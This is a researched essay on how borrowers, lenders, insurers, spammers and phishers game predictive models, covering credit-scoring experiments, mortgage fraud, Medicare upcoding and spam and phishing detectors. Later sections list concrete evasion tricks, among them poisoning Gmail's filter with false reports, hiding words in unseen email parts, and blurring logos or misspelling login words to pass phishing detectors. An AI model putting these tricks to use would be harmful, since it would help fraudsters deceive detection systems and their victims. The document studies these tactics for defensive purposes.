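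Larger loans would give everyone more reason to manipulate their scores. The formula implies that ten times the reward produces ten times the change in behaviour, but payments in the experiment stopped at about $10 a week. Nobody knows whether manipulation would be as difficult for a $500 loan, when a borrower might pay for software that sends texts automatically. But if a lender examined six months of phone records, the borrower would have to keep up the changed behaviour for much longer than a week.

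The participants were volunteers who could travel to a research centre and had agreed to let an app monitor them. The calculator made the open rules unusually easy to understand, so people given only a written formula might respond less. The rules also predicted fixed traits instead of repayment. Sending fewer texts for a week does not change anyone's income, but a borrower who changes their finances to get a loan may also change their chance of repaying it, as Carla might by paying off her card.

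### When lenders have to give reasons

The loss from openness matters because lenders can't always choose secrecy. In the United States, Regulation B, which implements the Equal Credit Opportunity Act, requires a lender that refuses an application to give the specific main reasons or tell the applicant how to get them. Saying that the applicant's score was too low is not enough. The official commentary suggests that giving more than four reasons is unlikely to help. Under the Fair Credit Reporting Act, an insurer that charges someone more because of a credit report must also notify them, so disclosure duties cover some prices as well as refusals.

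The European Union's General Data Protection Regulation entitles people to "meaningful information about the logic" of certain automated decisions. The EU Court of Justice interpreted this phrase in February 2025 in *Dun & Bradstreet Austria*, a case in which a mobile phone company had refused a customer a €10-a-month contract after an automated credit check. The court held that the customer was entitled to an intelligible explanation of which personal data the check had used and how. Saying how far different data would have changed the result might be enough, but a complex formula would not. A company that claims a trade secret must show the disputed information to a regulator or court, which then decides how much the customer may see.

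An explanation of how different data would change the result resembles the experiment's calculator, although it covers only one person's case and arrives after the decision. An American notice gives less detail, and might state that an applicant uses too much of their available credit but not how much would be acceptable. The experiment compared only full disclosure with none, so it did not measure the harm from such partial explanations. But participants who saw no formula often changed their behaviour in the wrong direction, and a notice giving only the right direction would have corrected that.

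The EU's AI Act adds duties for high-risk models, which include those that assess people's creditworthiness or set prices for life and health insurance, but not car insurance models or systems that detect financial fraud. Developers of high-risk models will have to test their accuracy and protect them against attempts to manipulate their results, including poisoning and evasion. The Act also gives people a right to an explanation of the model's role in a decision. The main duties were due to start in August 2026, but an amending law that took effect in July 2026 postponed them to 2 December 2027 for credit and insurance models, as The National Law Review reported that month in *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force*.

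A lender that must explain its decisions and resist manipulation has a reason to choose features that are hard to fake. If it tells applicants that they send too many texts, they can easily stop texting for a week, but if the problem is how much they owe, they have to find the money to repay the debt or a way to hide it.

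## Mortgage, credit and insurance records of applicants and firms adapting to models

The researchers in Kenya could measure how people adapted because they set the rewards themselves. Anyone who studies real loans has to wait for a rule, a threshold or an incentive to change, then check whether the reported data shift while the true risk stays the same.

Suppose a lender announces that applicants with at least $50,000 in savings need not show bank statements. Before the announcement, 500 applicants a year reported savings slightly below $50,000 and 500 reported savings slightly above. Afterwards, 300 report slightly below and 700 slightly above. About 200 people seem to have responded to the rule, but a researcher can't tell from the counts how many saved more, borrowed from a relative for a week, or lied. Telling these apart requires a second measurement that the rule doesn't reward, such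 as later repayment or a tax return. If the 700 repay less reliably than the 300 despite claiming more savings, false claims are the most likely explanation.

Applicants can cluster on the favourable side of a threshold without being dishonest. *The Cost of Consumer Collateral* (Collier, Ellis and Keys, 2023) studies US government loans to households hit by disasters. Borrowers had to pledge their homes as collateral above a certain loan amount, and many avoided this by borrowing just under that amount, which requires no deception. The researchers estimate from this clustering that the median borrower would give up 40% of the loan to avoid pledging a home.

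### Lenders who sold their loans

In the best-documented failure of a lending model, lenders adapted to the model. American lenders made subprime mortgages, home loans to borrowers with weak credit records, and increasingly sold them to investors, a practice called securitization. Investors and rating agencies used statistical models to predict how many loans would default. The models' inputs included the borrower's credit score (usually Fair Isaac's FICO score) and the loan-to-value ratio (the loan amount as a share of the home's value).

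A loan officer can learn things that are missing from such a model's data, for example that an applicant is about to lose her job. Economists call this soft information because the lender can't prove it to whoever buys the loan. Collecting it takes time and money, and lenders have less reason to do so when they plan to sell the loan.

Suppose 100 applicants have the same score and the same loan-to-value ratio, and ten of them would each cost the owner of the loan $10,000. The lender can identify the ten by spending $300 on inquiries about each applicant. If it keeps every loan, it spends $30,000 to avoid losing $100,000. If it sells 85% of its loans, picked at random, at a price based only on the recorded features, its expected loss is $15,000, and the inquiries cost more than they save. With these invented figures, a lender stops making inquiries once it sells more than 70% of its loans.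 Lenders actually securitized about 30% of subprime loans in 1997 and almost 85% in 2006.

Rajan, Seru and Vig (2015), in *The failure of models that predict failure*, tested this explanation on securitized subprime mortgages from those years. An earlier version with the same title (Rajan, Seru and Vig, 2009) gives detailed figures. The researchers fitted a default model to about 268,000 loans made from 1997 to 2000, when lenders sold relatively few, and used it to predict which later loans would default within two years. In the table, the predicted rate is the actual rate minus the reported error.

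| Year of loan | Average credit score | Predicted defaults | Actual defaults | Error in percentage points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2001 | 611 | 12.0% | 16.0% | 4.0 |
| 2002 | 624 | 9.4% | 14.1% | 4.7 |
| 2003 | 637 | 6.9% | 11.9% | 5.0 |
| 2004 | 639 | 6.1% | 13.9% | 7.8 |
| 2005 | 639 | 6.4% | 21.1% | 14.7 |
| 2006 | 636 | 7.7% | 33.2% | 25.5 |

The model predicted that loans made in 2006 would be safer than those made in 2001, but they defaulted twice as often. It predicted 77 defaults per 1,000 of the 2006 loans, but there were 332.

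The errors were largest for borrowers with low scores and high loan-to-value ratios, and for those who supplied little or no proof of income. A loan officer's inquiries would have revealed the most about these applicants. A version of the model refitted each year on all earlier loans underpredicted defaults in 2006 by 20.1 percentage points for borrowers with little documentation and by 9.8 points for those with full documentation. In 2001 and 2002, the two groups' errors had been about the same.

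Interest rates provide more direct evidence of what lenders did. The credit score and loan-to-value ratio explained only 3% of the variation in borrowers' rates in 1997, but 50% by 2006. Lenders had once charged quite different rates to borrowers with the same score and ratio, presumably because they knew something else about them, but this became less common. The 2015 version concludes that lenders came to base rates only on the features they reported to investors.

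This could happen without anyone falsifying data. A borrower's score of 620 in 2006 could be accurate, but the lender had stopped turning away the riskier people with that score. Theorists who study gaming often assume that people change their features while the relation between features and repayment stays fixed. Here the relation itself changed, so an investor could not have found the problem by checking the data for false entries.

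### House prices and other rival explanations

House prices fell sharply towards the end of this period, and a borrower whose home is worth less than the loan has less reason to keep paying. Rajan and colleagues therefore gave the model the actual change in each state's house prices over the two years after each loan, which no forecaster could have known when the loan was made.

| Error in percentage points | 2005 loans | 2006 loans |
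|---|---|---|
| Model fitted to 1997–2000 loans | 14.7 | 25.5 |
| Model refitted on all earlier years | 8.3 | 15.1 |
| Refitted, with later house prices | 4.9 | 6.1 |

House prices account for a large part of the error in the two worst years. They may also account for some of the remaining 6 points, since prices in particular towns can fall much more steeply than the state average. But they don't explain the errors for loans made in 2004 or earlier, which changed little when house prices were added. National prices did not drop below their level of two years before until August 2007, too late to affect the two-year record of those loans.

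The spread of interest rates among people with the same score narrowed, most of all at low scores. This is evidence against the explanation that lenders knowingly accepted riskier borrowers because securitization also made funding cheaper. If they had, they should have charged the riskier borrowers more, which would have widened the spread.

Borrowers might also have inflated their credit scores before applying. A temporary boost should wear off, so the researchers checked another set of loans for scores that fell within a year of the loan. Such falls were more common among borrowers with high scores, for whom the default model made its smallest errors. If score manipulation explained the results, the falls would have been more common where the model's errors were larger.

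Kiefer and Mayock (2020), in *Why Do Models That Predict Failure Fail?*, raise a more serious objection. They tested logistic regressions and random forests on mortgages of every type made between 2004 and 2016. Both kinds of model quickly became inaccurate when applied to loans from other years, and this continued after 2008, when private securitization had almost disappeared. Kiefer and Mayock attribute this to the economy, because loans with the same features at the time of application are followed by different changes in income and house prices in different years. Patterns learned from one period therefore produce wrong predictions in another. Training on a mixture of good and bad years generally made the logistic regressions more stable but did little for the random forests.

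A default model can therefore fail badly without any lender exploiting it, so the failure alone is poor evidence of adaptation. The case for adaptation depends on the pattern of the failure. A changing economy does not obviously explain why interest rates came to depend more on the two recorded features, or why a gap opened between borrowers with and without documents who lived in largely the same areas. That gap may also have arisen because people who don't have to prove their income can lie about it. Lenders probably did cause part of the error, but their share was much smaller than the 25.5 points for 2006.

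### Overstated savings and incomes

Garmaise (2015), in *Borrower Misreporting and Loan Performance*, found that many more mortgage applicants reported personal assets just above a round number than just below it. Those just above were almost 25 percentage points more likely to fall behind on their payments, although they claimed to own slightly more. On average, 20% of the group fell behind. Where the lender had not verified the assets, the difference was over 40 points.

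Some of the people above the line must have told the truth, so the gap for those who lied was probably wider. If half of the people above the line were honest and as reliable as those just below it, the other half would have been about 50 percentage points more likely to fall behind.

A preference for round numbers can also reflect someone's finances rather than a lie. In *The Luxury of Rounding*, Hu and Kraft (2026) found that people on an online lending platform who asked for an unusual, exact amount repaid less reliably than those who asked for a round sum. Their explanation is that people short of money have more reason to work out exactly what they need. Round numbers are therefore a risky basis for accusing an individual, but this doesn't undermine Garmaise's result, because borrowers in his study whose figures were above round numbers did worse, and the effect was stronger where nobody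 had checked.

Garmaise also added such behavioural clues to a model of default risk, which helped it identify more of the loans that went bad but led it to misjudge some safe ones. The improvement might not last if borrowers learned about the clues, since a person inventing savings can report $53,400 as easily as $50,000.

Mian and Sufi (2017), in *Fraudulent Income Overstatement on Mortgage Applications During the Credit Expansion*, looked for false incomes by comparing what home buyers stated on mortgage applications with what residents of the same zip code reported to the US tax authority. Across about 3,000 zip codes, stated incomes grew two percentage points a year faster than reported incomes between 2002 and 2005. In areas with the most subprime borrowers, buyers in 2005 claimed on average 2.5 times the income of existing residents, up from between 1.7 and 2 times in earlier years.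 The earlier pattern had returned by 2011.

The obvious innocent explanation is that richer people were moving into poor neighbourhoods. Adelino, Schoar and Severino had taken the stated incomes as true and concluded that the lending boom did not favour borrowers whom lenders would once have refused. Mian and Sufi disagree, and they have several kinds of evidence against the idea of richer newcomers:

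- A national survey asked recent home buyers with mortgages about their incomes. Adjusted for inflation, these fell by more than 0.5% a year from 2000 to 2005, while incomes on mortgage applications rose by 3.7% a year.
- People who moved into the areas with the largest gaps had no better credit scores than those who already lived there.
- After 2005, defaults in these areas soared. Wages there grew about 3 percentage points a year more slowly until 2012 than in areas with small gaps.

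The survey is especially persuasive because it covers the same kind of people as the applications, so a change in who was buying can't explain the difference. The zip-code comparison lacks this advantage, but states with a large gap on one measure also had a large gap on the other.

Chicago Booth's *How fraud fueled the housing boom and increased poverty*, a summary of the research, reports that stated and taxed incomes rose and fell together from 1991 to 2007, except between 2002 and 2005 for loans that did not meet the stricter standards of the government-backed mortgage companies. Stated incomes therefore became unreliable in the years and on the loans for which lenders asked for the least proof.

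*Liar's Loan?* (Jiang, Nelson and Vytlacil, 2014) studied loans from one large mortgage bank between 2004 and 2008. Borrowers with little documentation were 5 to 8 percentage points more likely to fall behind on payments, and their recorded characteristics did not explain the difference. According to Mian and Sufi, the same research estimated that income on these loans was overstated by 28.7% on average, and called that a lower bound because it assumed that fully documented borrowers had told the truth.

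### Who was deceiving whom

These studies show that many of the figures were false, but not that borrowers invented them. Mian and Sufi suggest that borrowers and loan sellers may have worked together, and cite an $85 million penalty the Federal Reserve imposed on Wells Fargo, partly because its employees had falsified incomes on applications. A borrower might sign a form without knowing that a salesman had added $20,000 to her salary.

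Piskorski, Seru and Witkin (2013), in *Asset Quality Misrepresentation by Financial Intermediaries*, argue that false information also came from the firms selling mortgages to investors, which misstated whether borrowers lived in the homes and whether they had taken out a second loan on them. Both facts affect the risk of default, so a model given the false values would have predicted too low a risk.

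Much of the fraud in these records would have worked as well on a human underwriter as on a model. The records seldom show whether someone gave a false income to pass an automated threshold or simply to look richer. They do show that when a model relies on an unverified figure, any lie in that figure distorts the result, whether it was meant to fool the model or a person.

A lender can check for a false income by asking for a tax return, but checking incomes doesn't protect an investor from a lender's careless selection of borrowers. The investor will still lose money if the lender records every feature truthfully but ignores the news that a borrower's factory is closing. The investor would have to give the lender a reason to choose carefully, for example by making it keep a share of each loan.

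### Renting a place on a stranger's card

Credit scores are harder to falsify than incomes because they come from banks' reports, but people found a way to buy a better credit history. *Credit Where None is Due?* (Avery, Brevoort and Canner, 2010), a study by Federal Reserve staff, describes the method. A cardholder can name an "authorized user", who may spend on the account but isn't liable for the debt. The account's whole history then appears on that person's credit record, including the years before they joined.

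In 2007, companies began charging people with poor credit records to join the credit card accounts of strangers with good ones. The cardholder received part of the fee. The customer got neither a card nor the account number, so the cardholder ran little risk of unexpected spending.

The opportunity came from a rule meant to help married women. Since 1975, Regulation B has required lenders to report an account under both spouses' names if both may use it, and to consider that account when either applies for credit. Before that, many women had no credit history because banks reported joint accounts only in the husband's name. But banks generally report all authorized users without saying which are spouses, so a company that builds credit scores can't tell a wife who has helped run an account for 20 years from a stranger added last week.

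The benefit depends on how much other information the record contains. Suppose Farah has one account, opened a year ago, and rents a place on an account that is 15 years old. The average age of her accounts rises from 1 year to 8. George has 16 accounts with an average age of 8 years. If he rents a place on the same account, his average rises only to 8.4 years.

Avery and colleagues simulated adding an old account with a good payment history to people's credit records and calculated the new scores. They used a national sample of about 300,000 records and a scoring model that Federal Reserve staff had built to resemble commercial ones. Scores could rise substantially, mainly for people with few accounts or short credit histories.

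This shows what renting could achieve, but not how many people did it. The records date from 2003 and 2004, before the companies appeared, and over a third of the people with enough data to score were already authorized users on at least one account. Most were presumably relatives of the account holders. The rating agency Fitch had found authorized-user accounts on the records of borrowers who defaulted despite high scores, but such accounts were so common that this doesn't prove the borrowers had rented them. A parent who adds a student to a family card can raise the student's score in the same way without intending to deceive anyone.

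The score's makers could have ignored all authorized-user accounts, as the competing VantageScore did. When Avery and colleagues rebuilt their model without these accounts, most scores hardly changed, but the model predicted repayment slightly less well. People who had the accounts also scored better on VantageScore, which doesn't count them, so they tended to be good borrowers anyway.

Fair Isaac, which had treated authorized users and account holders alike, chose to give authorized-user accounts less weight. This is the recommended response under Frankel and Kartik's model when a feature is informative but easy to manipulate. It reduces the gain for people who rent authorized-user status without discarding the history of genuine spouses. Honest users also benefit less, since Farah's score would now rise less even if the old account belonged to her husband.

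As of 2010, the Federal Trade Commission had taken no action against the companies that rent out authorized-user status. A person who rents this status supplies no false figure, unlike someone who lies about income. The bank correctly reports the person as an authorized user, but that status no longer indicates what it did in the data used to train the model.

### Insurers paid according to a risk model

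US health insurers can gain from a model by making their customers look sicker. Medicare, the public programme for older people, lets its members choose private plans, known as Medicare Advantage. The government pays each plan more for patients with higher risk scores, which are predictions of cost based largely on recorded diagnoses. Doctors in traditional Medicare are paid mostly for treatment, so they have less reason to record every condition.

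Geruso and Layton (2020), in *Upcoding*, estimated how much private plans raised these scores. They compared changes in the average score of everyone in a local market as private plans gained members. A simple comparison of private and traditional patients would not work, because healthier people may prefer private plans.

Suppose a county's residents would average a score of 1.00 in traditional Medicare, and private plans record scores 10% higher for the same people. With a fifth of residents in private plans, the county average is 1.02. If that share doubles to two-fifths, the average rises to 1.04, although nobody has become sicker. If private plans only attracted healthier people and recorded diagnoses the same way traditional Medicare does, the average would not change, because switching plans doesn't change who lives in the county.

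Geruso and Layton found that patients' risk scores were 6% to 16% higher in private plans than they would have been in traditional Medicare. The difference was larger where insurers and doctors were more closely integrated, which suggests that it depended on how much influence an insurer had over what doctors recorded.

Better record-keeping could account for much of this without any fraud. For example, a nurse sent by a private plan to a patient's home may find diabetes that the family doctor hadn't recorded. The government still overpays in such cases because it sets payments using traditional Medicare's less complete records. A plan that records the same patients more thoroughly gets more money for people who cost no more to treat. The study measures this overpayment well, but it can't separate the true extra diagnoses from the false ones.

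Investigators have to do that case by case. In January 2026, the US Justice Department announced that affiliates of Kaiser Permanente, a large insurer and hospital group, would pay $556 million to settle allegations that they had pressed doctors to add diagnoses to Medicare Advantage patients' records, often months after the visit. The settlement is not a finding of liability, and its size doesn't show how common the practice is elsewhere.

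The government has also changed the model and the payments. It must reduce private plans' scores by a fixed percentage, at least 5.9% since 2018, because they record more diagnoses than traditional Medicare. After this reduction, a plan that records 10% more than traditional Medicare gets a score of 1.035 for an average patient, while a plan that records no more gets 0.941. The reduction therefore penalises plans that don't record more and gives them a reason to start, much as raising a lending threshold to counter gaming makes it harder for honest applicants to get a loan.

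Under a revised risk model, phased in from 2024 to 2026, plans no longer get extra payment for more than 2,000 diagnosis codes. Like Fair Isaac's change, this also affects honest cases, because a plan gets less for a patient who really has a dropped condition that makes treatment more expensive.

### Mileage and driving monitors

Car insurers rely on drivers to report their mileage, and a lower figure usually means a lower premium. The most famous evidence of misreporting comes from a retracted paper, *Signing at the Beginning Makes Ethics Salient* (Shu, Mazar and colleagues, 2012). It reported that insurance customers who signed a promise of honesty before giving their odometer readings declared about 10% more driving than those who signed afterwards. The journal retracted it after the research blog Data Colada presented strong evidence in 2021 that someone had fabricated the data. The yearly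 mileages were spread almost evenly between zero and 50,000 and then stopped abruptly, whereas real mileages cluster around typical distances.

A sound study would compare the mileage drivers state with later odometer readings from garages or inspections. A mismatch would not prove that a driver lied, because people are bad at predicting how far they will drive, and a new job or a rise in fuel prices can upset an honest estimate. A change in the insurer's prices would help to distinguish lying from bad forecasting. If the insurer began to charge more above 10,000 miles, and statements of 9,900 became common while odometer readings stayed the same, bad forecasting would be a very unlikely explanation for the change.

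Some insurers monitor driving with a device or a phone app. Jin and Vasserman (2021), in *Buying Data from Consumers*, studied an American insurer that offered discounts to drivers who agreed to be monitored for a limited period. They estimate that drivers became 30% safer while they were monitored. Claims records show fewer accidents, which suggests that they did drive more safely. If they had mainly fooled the device, for example by leaving it out of the car on risky trips, their scores would have improved but their accidents would not have fallen.

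The insurer benefits from safer driving while it lasts, but has to base later premiums on behaviour that may not continue. Suppose a driver's claims normally cost $500 a year, and careful driving lowers this to an annual rate of $350 during the monitored months. An insurer that bases the next year's premium on $350 will lose $150 if the driver returns to old habits. The insurer could correct for this if every driver improved by the same 30%, but drivers probably differ, as the gamers in Frankel and Kartik's model do.

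## What operators' logs and practitioners' surveys show

Lending and insurance records contain the results of deception but seldom show whether anyone was trying to fool a model. Companies that run spam and phishing detectors can see the attempts themselves, and a few have described what they saw. However, their logs identify only the attacks that a person or another part of the system recognised.

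### False reports to Gmail

Bursztein reports that spammers made at least four large attempts to shift Gmail's filter between the end of November 2017 and early 2018, each time by marking huge numbers of spam emails as "not spam". He says Google regularly sees some of the most advanced groups do this. But he doesn't say how far the filter moved or how much more spam got through, so his account shows only that skilled spammers thought poisoning the filter was worth the effort.

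He recommends three countermeasures. One is to limit how much of the training data can come from any one user or internet address. Suppose, with invented figures, that 100,000 honest users each report two wrongly junked emails, while a spammer with 1,000 accounts files 1,000 false reports from each. The spammer supplies 83% of all reports. If the operator counts at most five reports per account, the spammer's share falls to 2.4%. To match the honest users' total, the spammer would need 40,000 accounts, which would cost $20,000 at 50 cents each. The operator can also give less weight to each further report from the same user. If every report counts half as much as the one before, an account's reports will always total less than two full ones.

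The operator can also test a new model in a "dark launch" before relying on it. Both the new and old models classify the same live mail, but only the old model's classifications take effect. If the new model would deliver thousands of emails that the old one junks, engineers can look for the cause. A patient attacker might avoid detection by shifting the filter slightly in each round, as in the "boiling frog" attack on a traffic detector, because the operator compares each version only with the last.

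Bursztein's third countermeasure would help against such slow shifts. The operator keeps a fixed set of known attacks and ordinary messages, and every new model must classify them correctly before it goes into use. Because the set stays the same, a model fails the test once enough small shifts have added up. But the test protects only the kinds of mail in the set. It would probably miss the attack in which a company poisons a customer's filter against a competitor's bid, since the operator has never seen that bid.

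False feedback can also harm innocent people. Bursztein describes attackers who report competitors' legitimate content as abusive, and others who buy fake "likes" for someone else's content so that Google will punish the wrong person. He advises operators always to check user feedback against other evidence before imposing a penalty.

Some spammers exploited the mail program instead of the filter's model. One noticed that when an email contained several copies of the same part, Gmail displayed only the last. He filled a hidden part with the names of reputable websites, so that the filter would take them into account but the reader would not see them. This good-word attack required no knowledge of the filter's weights.

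### Four layers at Facebook

Most research on evading spam filters assumes that a single model classifies each message and that its verdict is visible right away. Apruzzese and colleagues, one of whom worked for Facebook's owner, Meta, describe a much more complicated system at Facebook, which checks each action, such as posting a picture with a link, in four layers.

| Layer | What Facebook checks | What it may find |
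|---|---|---|
| Automation | Whether a program is performing the action | Scripts and bots |
| Access | Whether the user obtained the account legitimately | Fake or stolen accounts |
| Activity | Whether the account behaves like an ordinary user's | Unusually fast posting, or odd patterns of contact |
| Application | Whether the content breaks the rules | Nudity, hate speech |

The deep-learning models that researchers usually attack are used mainly in the last layer of defense. The earlier layers should already have stopped most large campaigns, and what remains comes mainly from real people posting forbidden content on a small scale. *Facebook Immune System*, by Stein, Chen and Mangla, described a similar approach earlier, with real-time checks against attackers who had skilled full-time staff and access to botnets.

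A spammer must pass every layer, so rewording a post doesn't help if Facebook has already recognised the account as fake. The activity layer relies on professional spammers posting far more than ordinary users, which they have to do because few people buy counterfeit sunglasses from a stranger's post. A spammer who posts rarely and imitates normal behaviour is harder to catch but earns little. Apruzzese and colleagues consider it acceptable for this layer to miss such spammers.

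If each of the four layers independently stopped 80% of spam, only 0.16% would get through. Real layers are unlikely to be independent. A thief who takes over an account with a ten-year history may pass both the access and activity checks more easily. Apruzzese and colleagues state on a conference poster that only a small portion of malicious actions get past the system, but they give no figures, and their team included an employee of the operator.

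### Hiding the reason for a refusal

A spammer whom Facebook blocks usually can't tell which layer was responsible. If each of the four layers could be approached in ten ways and only one of the ten worked, a spammer who knew which layer had blocked each attempt could solve the layers one at a time, in at most 37 attempts. Without that information, the spammer might have to try all 10,000 combinations. Facebook may also respond to the same post differently at different times, by banning the account, removing the post, setting a puzzle that is hard for programs to solve, or waiting and watching.

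Limits on the number of attempts make such a search even slower. The automation layer stops people who query the system repeatedly within a short time, as many laboratory attacks do. Facebook can also lower the limit for an account that looks suspicious, but not enough to block. If it cut the limit from 100 posts a day to 10, for example, a spammer would need ten times as many accounts, while an honest user who posts twice a day would notice nothing. Facebook can therefore act on a weak suspicion without the harm a false alarm usually causes.

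Bursztein likewise advises operators to reveal as little as possible, delay any feedback, and avoid returning detailed error codes or confidence scores. Many security researchers distrust secrecy as a defence, following a long-standing principle of cryptography that a system should remain secure even if the enemy knows how it works. A reviewer of the paper by Apruzzese and colleagues similarly thought it reasonable to study attackers who can only query a system, but unreasonable to rely on a defence that works only while attackers don't know what it is.

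Apruzzese and colleagues agreed with the distinction, but replied that attackers with limited knowledge are a likely threat, so a defence designed to stop them can still be useful. Both sides could accept secrecy as a way to make attacks harder, provided the operator also plans for the secret to leak. Secrecy also harms honest people, because someone whose genuine payment fails gets no useful explanation. Lenders are less free to use secrecy because the law often requires them to give reasons.

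### Counts of blocked attacks

Payment companies publish figures on the card testing they block. In card testing, a thief tries many stolen card numbers on small purchases to find out which still work. The figures are claims that outsiders usually can't check, and the companies have an interest in them because they sell protection against this fraud.

Even an accurate count of blocked attacks can mislead. Suppose a thief's program tries 100,000 card numbers in a night and a payment company blocks 99,000 of them. The company can report 99,000 blocked attacks, which leaves out the 1,000 attempts that succeeded. If it later improves its system and shuts the program out after 50 attempts, it will report only 50 blocked attacks, and the better defence will look like a fall in crime.

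Card testing gives a thief more information about the cards than about the fraud detector. A refusal may mean the owner has cancelled the card, the number was wrong, or the detector blocked the payment. A high count of blocked tests is therefore weak evidence that thieves are studying how detectors work.

### Phishing pages that confused a detector

The most detailed study of a working detector's logs concerns phishing pages. Apruzzese and colleagues obtained records from a security company whose detector compares screenshots of web pages with the sites of well-known brands. Several image models detect logos and login forms and measure general resemblance, and the detector combines their results into a score.

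The researchers concentrated on the 40 web domains that phishers imitated most. In July 2022, the detector classified hundreds of thousands of pages and sent 9,174 uncertain ones to human analysts. Two of the researchers looked through screenshots of these pages for possible attempts to confuse the detector, and stopped when they had found 100 in about 4,600 screenshots. The other 98% were unlike anything in the training data, for example because a company had changed its logo. The researchers then examined the 100 pages more closely to learn what had confused the detector.

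| Feature of the page | Pages out of 100 |
|---|---|
| Company name in a different style | 25 |
| Blurred logo | 23 |
| Cropping | 20 |
| No company name | 16 |
| No logo | 13 |
| Different logo | 12 |
| Stretched logo | 11 |
| Several forms or images overlaid or in a grid | 10 |
| Patterned background | 8 |
| Disguised login words, such as "Passwrd" | 6 |
| Masking | 3 |

The counts add up to 147 because some pages combined several tricks. Many of the tricks stop software from reading a company's name in a picture, though a person can still read it. Phishers have used such methods for decades.

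Apruzzese and colleagues treat all of these as evasion, but a screenshot can't show what the page's maker intended. A blurred logo may be a deliberate trick or a bad copy. In *Do Users fall for Real Adversarial Phishing?* (2023), Draganovic, Dambra and colleagues obtained hundreds of pages that had got past a similar commercial detector and found that most were poorly made, so carelessness could plausibly explain some of them.

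To test whether such pages also deceive people, the researchers showed a selection to 126 participants without mentioning phishing. Some pages fooled most of the participants, even those with expertise in computing, while most people easily recognised others as fake. The researchers deliberately chose both good and bad imitations, so the results don't measure what share of evasive pages are dangerous. But a phisher has to deceive the visitor as well as the detector. Removing the bank's logo, for example, may help a page evade the detector but lose the phisher money if it makes customers suspicious.

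*Evaluating the Effectiveness and Robustness of Visual Similarity-based Phishing Detection Models* (Ji, Lee and colleagues, 2025) covered far more pages but used research models instead of a company's logs. It tested seven detectors on about 451,000 real phishing pages collected between July 2021 and July 2023. The detectors did notably worse than in their original tests. One identified 78% of the phishing pages but also flagged 93% of legitimate ones.

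Ji and colleagues examined 6,000 failures by hand and found three main causes. Some pages lacked something the detector depended on, such as a login form. Others had logos that the model confused with those of legitimate sites. The rest had simple changes, such as a different colour or "FACEBOOK" in capitals. The researchers describe these as methods of evasion, but the people who made the pages had probably never encountered these detectors. They may have been trying to evade other detectors, or not thinking about detectors at all.

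Ji and colleagues also altered logos themselves, using both visible changes and small calculated ones. Both kinds could seriously weaken logo-based detectors, and changes calculated against one model also worked against others. Calculated attacks would therefore be useful to phishers, though there is little sign that phishers use them.

### Do real attackers compute gradients?

Many laboratory attacks calculate gradients to choose which changes to make. The title of Apruzzese and colleagues' paper, *Real Attackers Don't Compute Gradients*, expresses doubt that criminals do this when easier methods work.

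The 100 phishing pages support this view, since their tricks are simple and old. Public incident records contained little evidence against it. In August 2022, the AI Incident Database held over 1,600 reports of failures, but a search for "evasion" returned only two and a search for "adversarial machine learning" returned only six. A simple method also won a 2020 malware contest. The winners got all 50 of their samples past every detector by hiding each malicious program inside another, a technique that was already well known.

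The paper's conclusion is more cautious than its title. Apruzzese and colleagues admit that it is extremely hard to tell whether the maker of a page calculated the changes or guessed them, and they end by writing that "perhaps real attackers do compute gradients—but we cannot prove it yet!"

The researchers found no calculated pages among 100, but they can't always recognise one. If they could, the finding would make it unlikely that such pages were more than about 3% of the evasive pages in the analysts' queue. The queue may also have left out the best-disguised pages. Draganovic and colleagues explain that the detector they studied blocks pages with high scores, passes pages with low scores as harmless, and sends only those in between to analysts. If the detector in the 2022 study worked the same way, a page disguised well enough to get a low score would never have reached the queue. Gradient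 attacks aim for a low score, so the sample was least likely to include the most successful ones.

Operators discover some successful evasions afterward. A cardholder usually complains about a payment she didn't make, so the bank learns that its detector missed a fraud, though the record doesn't show how the thief chose the amount. But a company may never find out about an intruder who copies files and leaves.

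Another objection is that an attacker can reach the same result without gradients. *Evaluating the Robustness of a Production Malware Detection System* (2025), a study of Gmail's malware defences, used gradients to find promising changes to a file and then tested them. It notes that an attacker could instead try random changes and keep whichever worked best.

A gradient helps an attacker more when each attempt costs more. Suppose 10 of 1,000 possible changes would defeat a detector. Trying them in random order would take about 91 attempts on average, while a gradient might cut that to five. On a private copy of the model, both searches would take seconds. If each attempt used up a $10 stolen card, the random search would cost about $910 and the gradient search $50. But to get a useful gradient, a card thief would first need a good surrogate of the bank's model.

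A public exchange in July 2022 shows why companies and researchers disagree about these attacks. Joshua Saxe, chief scientist of the AI team at the security company Sophos, wrote on Twitter that adversarial examples were not the team's first concern. Battista Biggio, a prominent researcher in the field, replied that an automatic search for harmless-looking changes to a file might still reveal blind spots, even in a complex system. Konstantin Berlin, the head of Sophos AI, asked why the company should prioritize this attack when many other, more common attacks already got past detectors.

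Berlin also argued that a criminal can easily calculate a disguise, but would find it hard to build a tool that produces many different disguises with no common trace for defenders to recognise. He bet that Sophos would block most published attacks within a few hours if anyone used them on a large scale. Biggio answered that he meant his research to expose the weaknesses of certain models, and had never claimed it could defeat a complete antivirus product.

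Apruzzese and colleagues think the two men had different attackers in mind. Berlin was worried about a criminal who sends the same kind of file to thousands of victims, which gives defenders many chances to notice it. Many research papers study a subtler attacker, who might target a single company. Berlin's bet is plausible for the first kind of attacker but has little bearing on the second, and nobody in the exchange tested it.

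The evidence has not become much stronger since. In May 2026, elShehaby and Matrawy cited Apruzzese and colleagues to support the claim that there is no concrete evidence of a real attacker using gradients to evade an intrusion detector. But the 2022 logs came from a phishing detector and contained no network intrusions. The lack of known cases is good evidence that gradient attacks are uncommon in large phishing campaigns, but much weaker evidence that they are uncommon in network intrusions, where both failed and successful attacks are harder to see.

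If phishers mostly blur logos and misspell words, a company gets more for its money by analyzing a page's text as well as its images than by training its model on tiny calculated changes. Ji and colleagues recommend combining text and images, and suggest removing visual noise from pictures, which would help against calculated changes too.

### What researchers study

Apruzzese and colleagues also measured how far research differs from practice by reviewing all 1,549 papers published between 2019 and 2021 at four leading computer-security conferences. Of these, 88 dealt with attacks on machine-learning models or defences against them, and 78 of the 88 considered only deep learning. The other ten covered simpler methods such as decision trees and linear models, which are common in fraud detection and credit scoring.

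About 63% of the 88 papers used images. Apruzzese and colleagues report that only 5% considered malware, phishing or network intrusion, but their own list includes at least seven papers (8%) on malware and phishing alone. About a fifth of the papers tested a system in real use, but none of those systems was hidden like Facebook's, where outsiders may not know that a model has judged them.

About 27% of the papers didn't mention the cost of attacks, and only three gave a figure in money. One priced projectors for confusing a camera-based detector and found that some sold for a few hundred dollars. The other two calculated that the queries for their attacks would cost only a few dollars at the prices of commercial machine-learning services. None of the papers' cost estimates included the attacker's working time.

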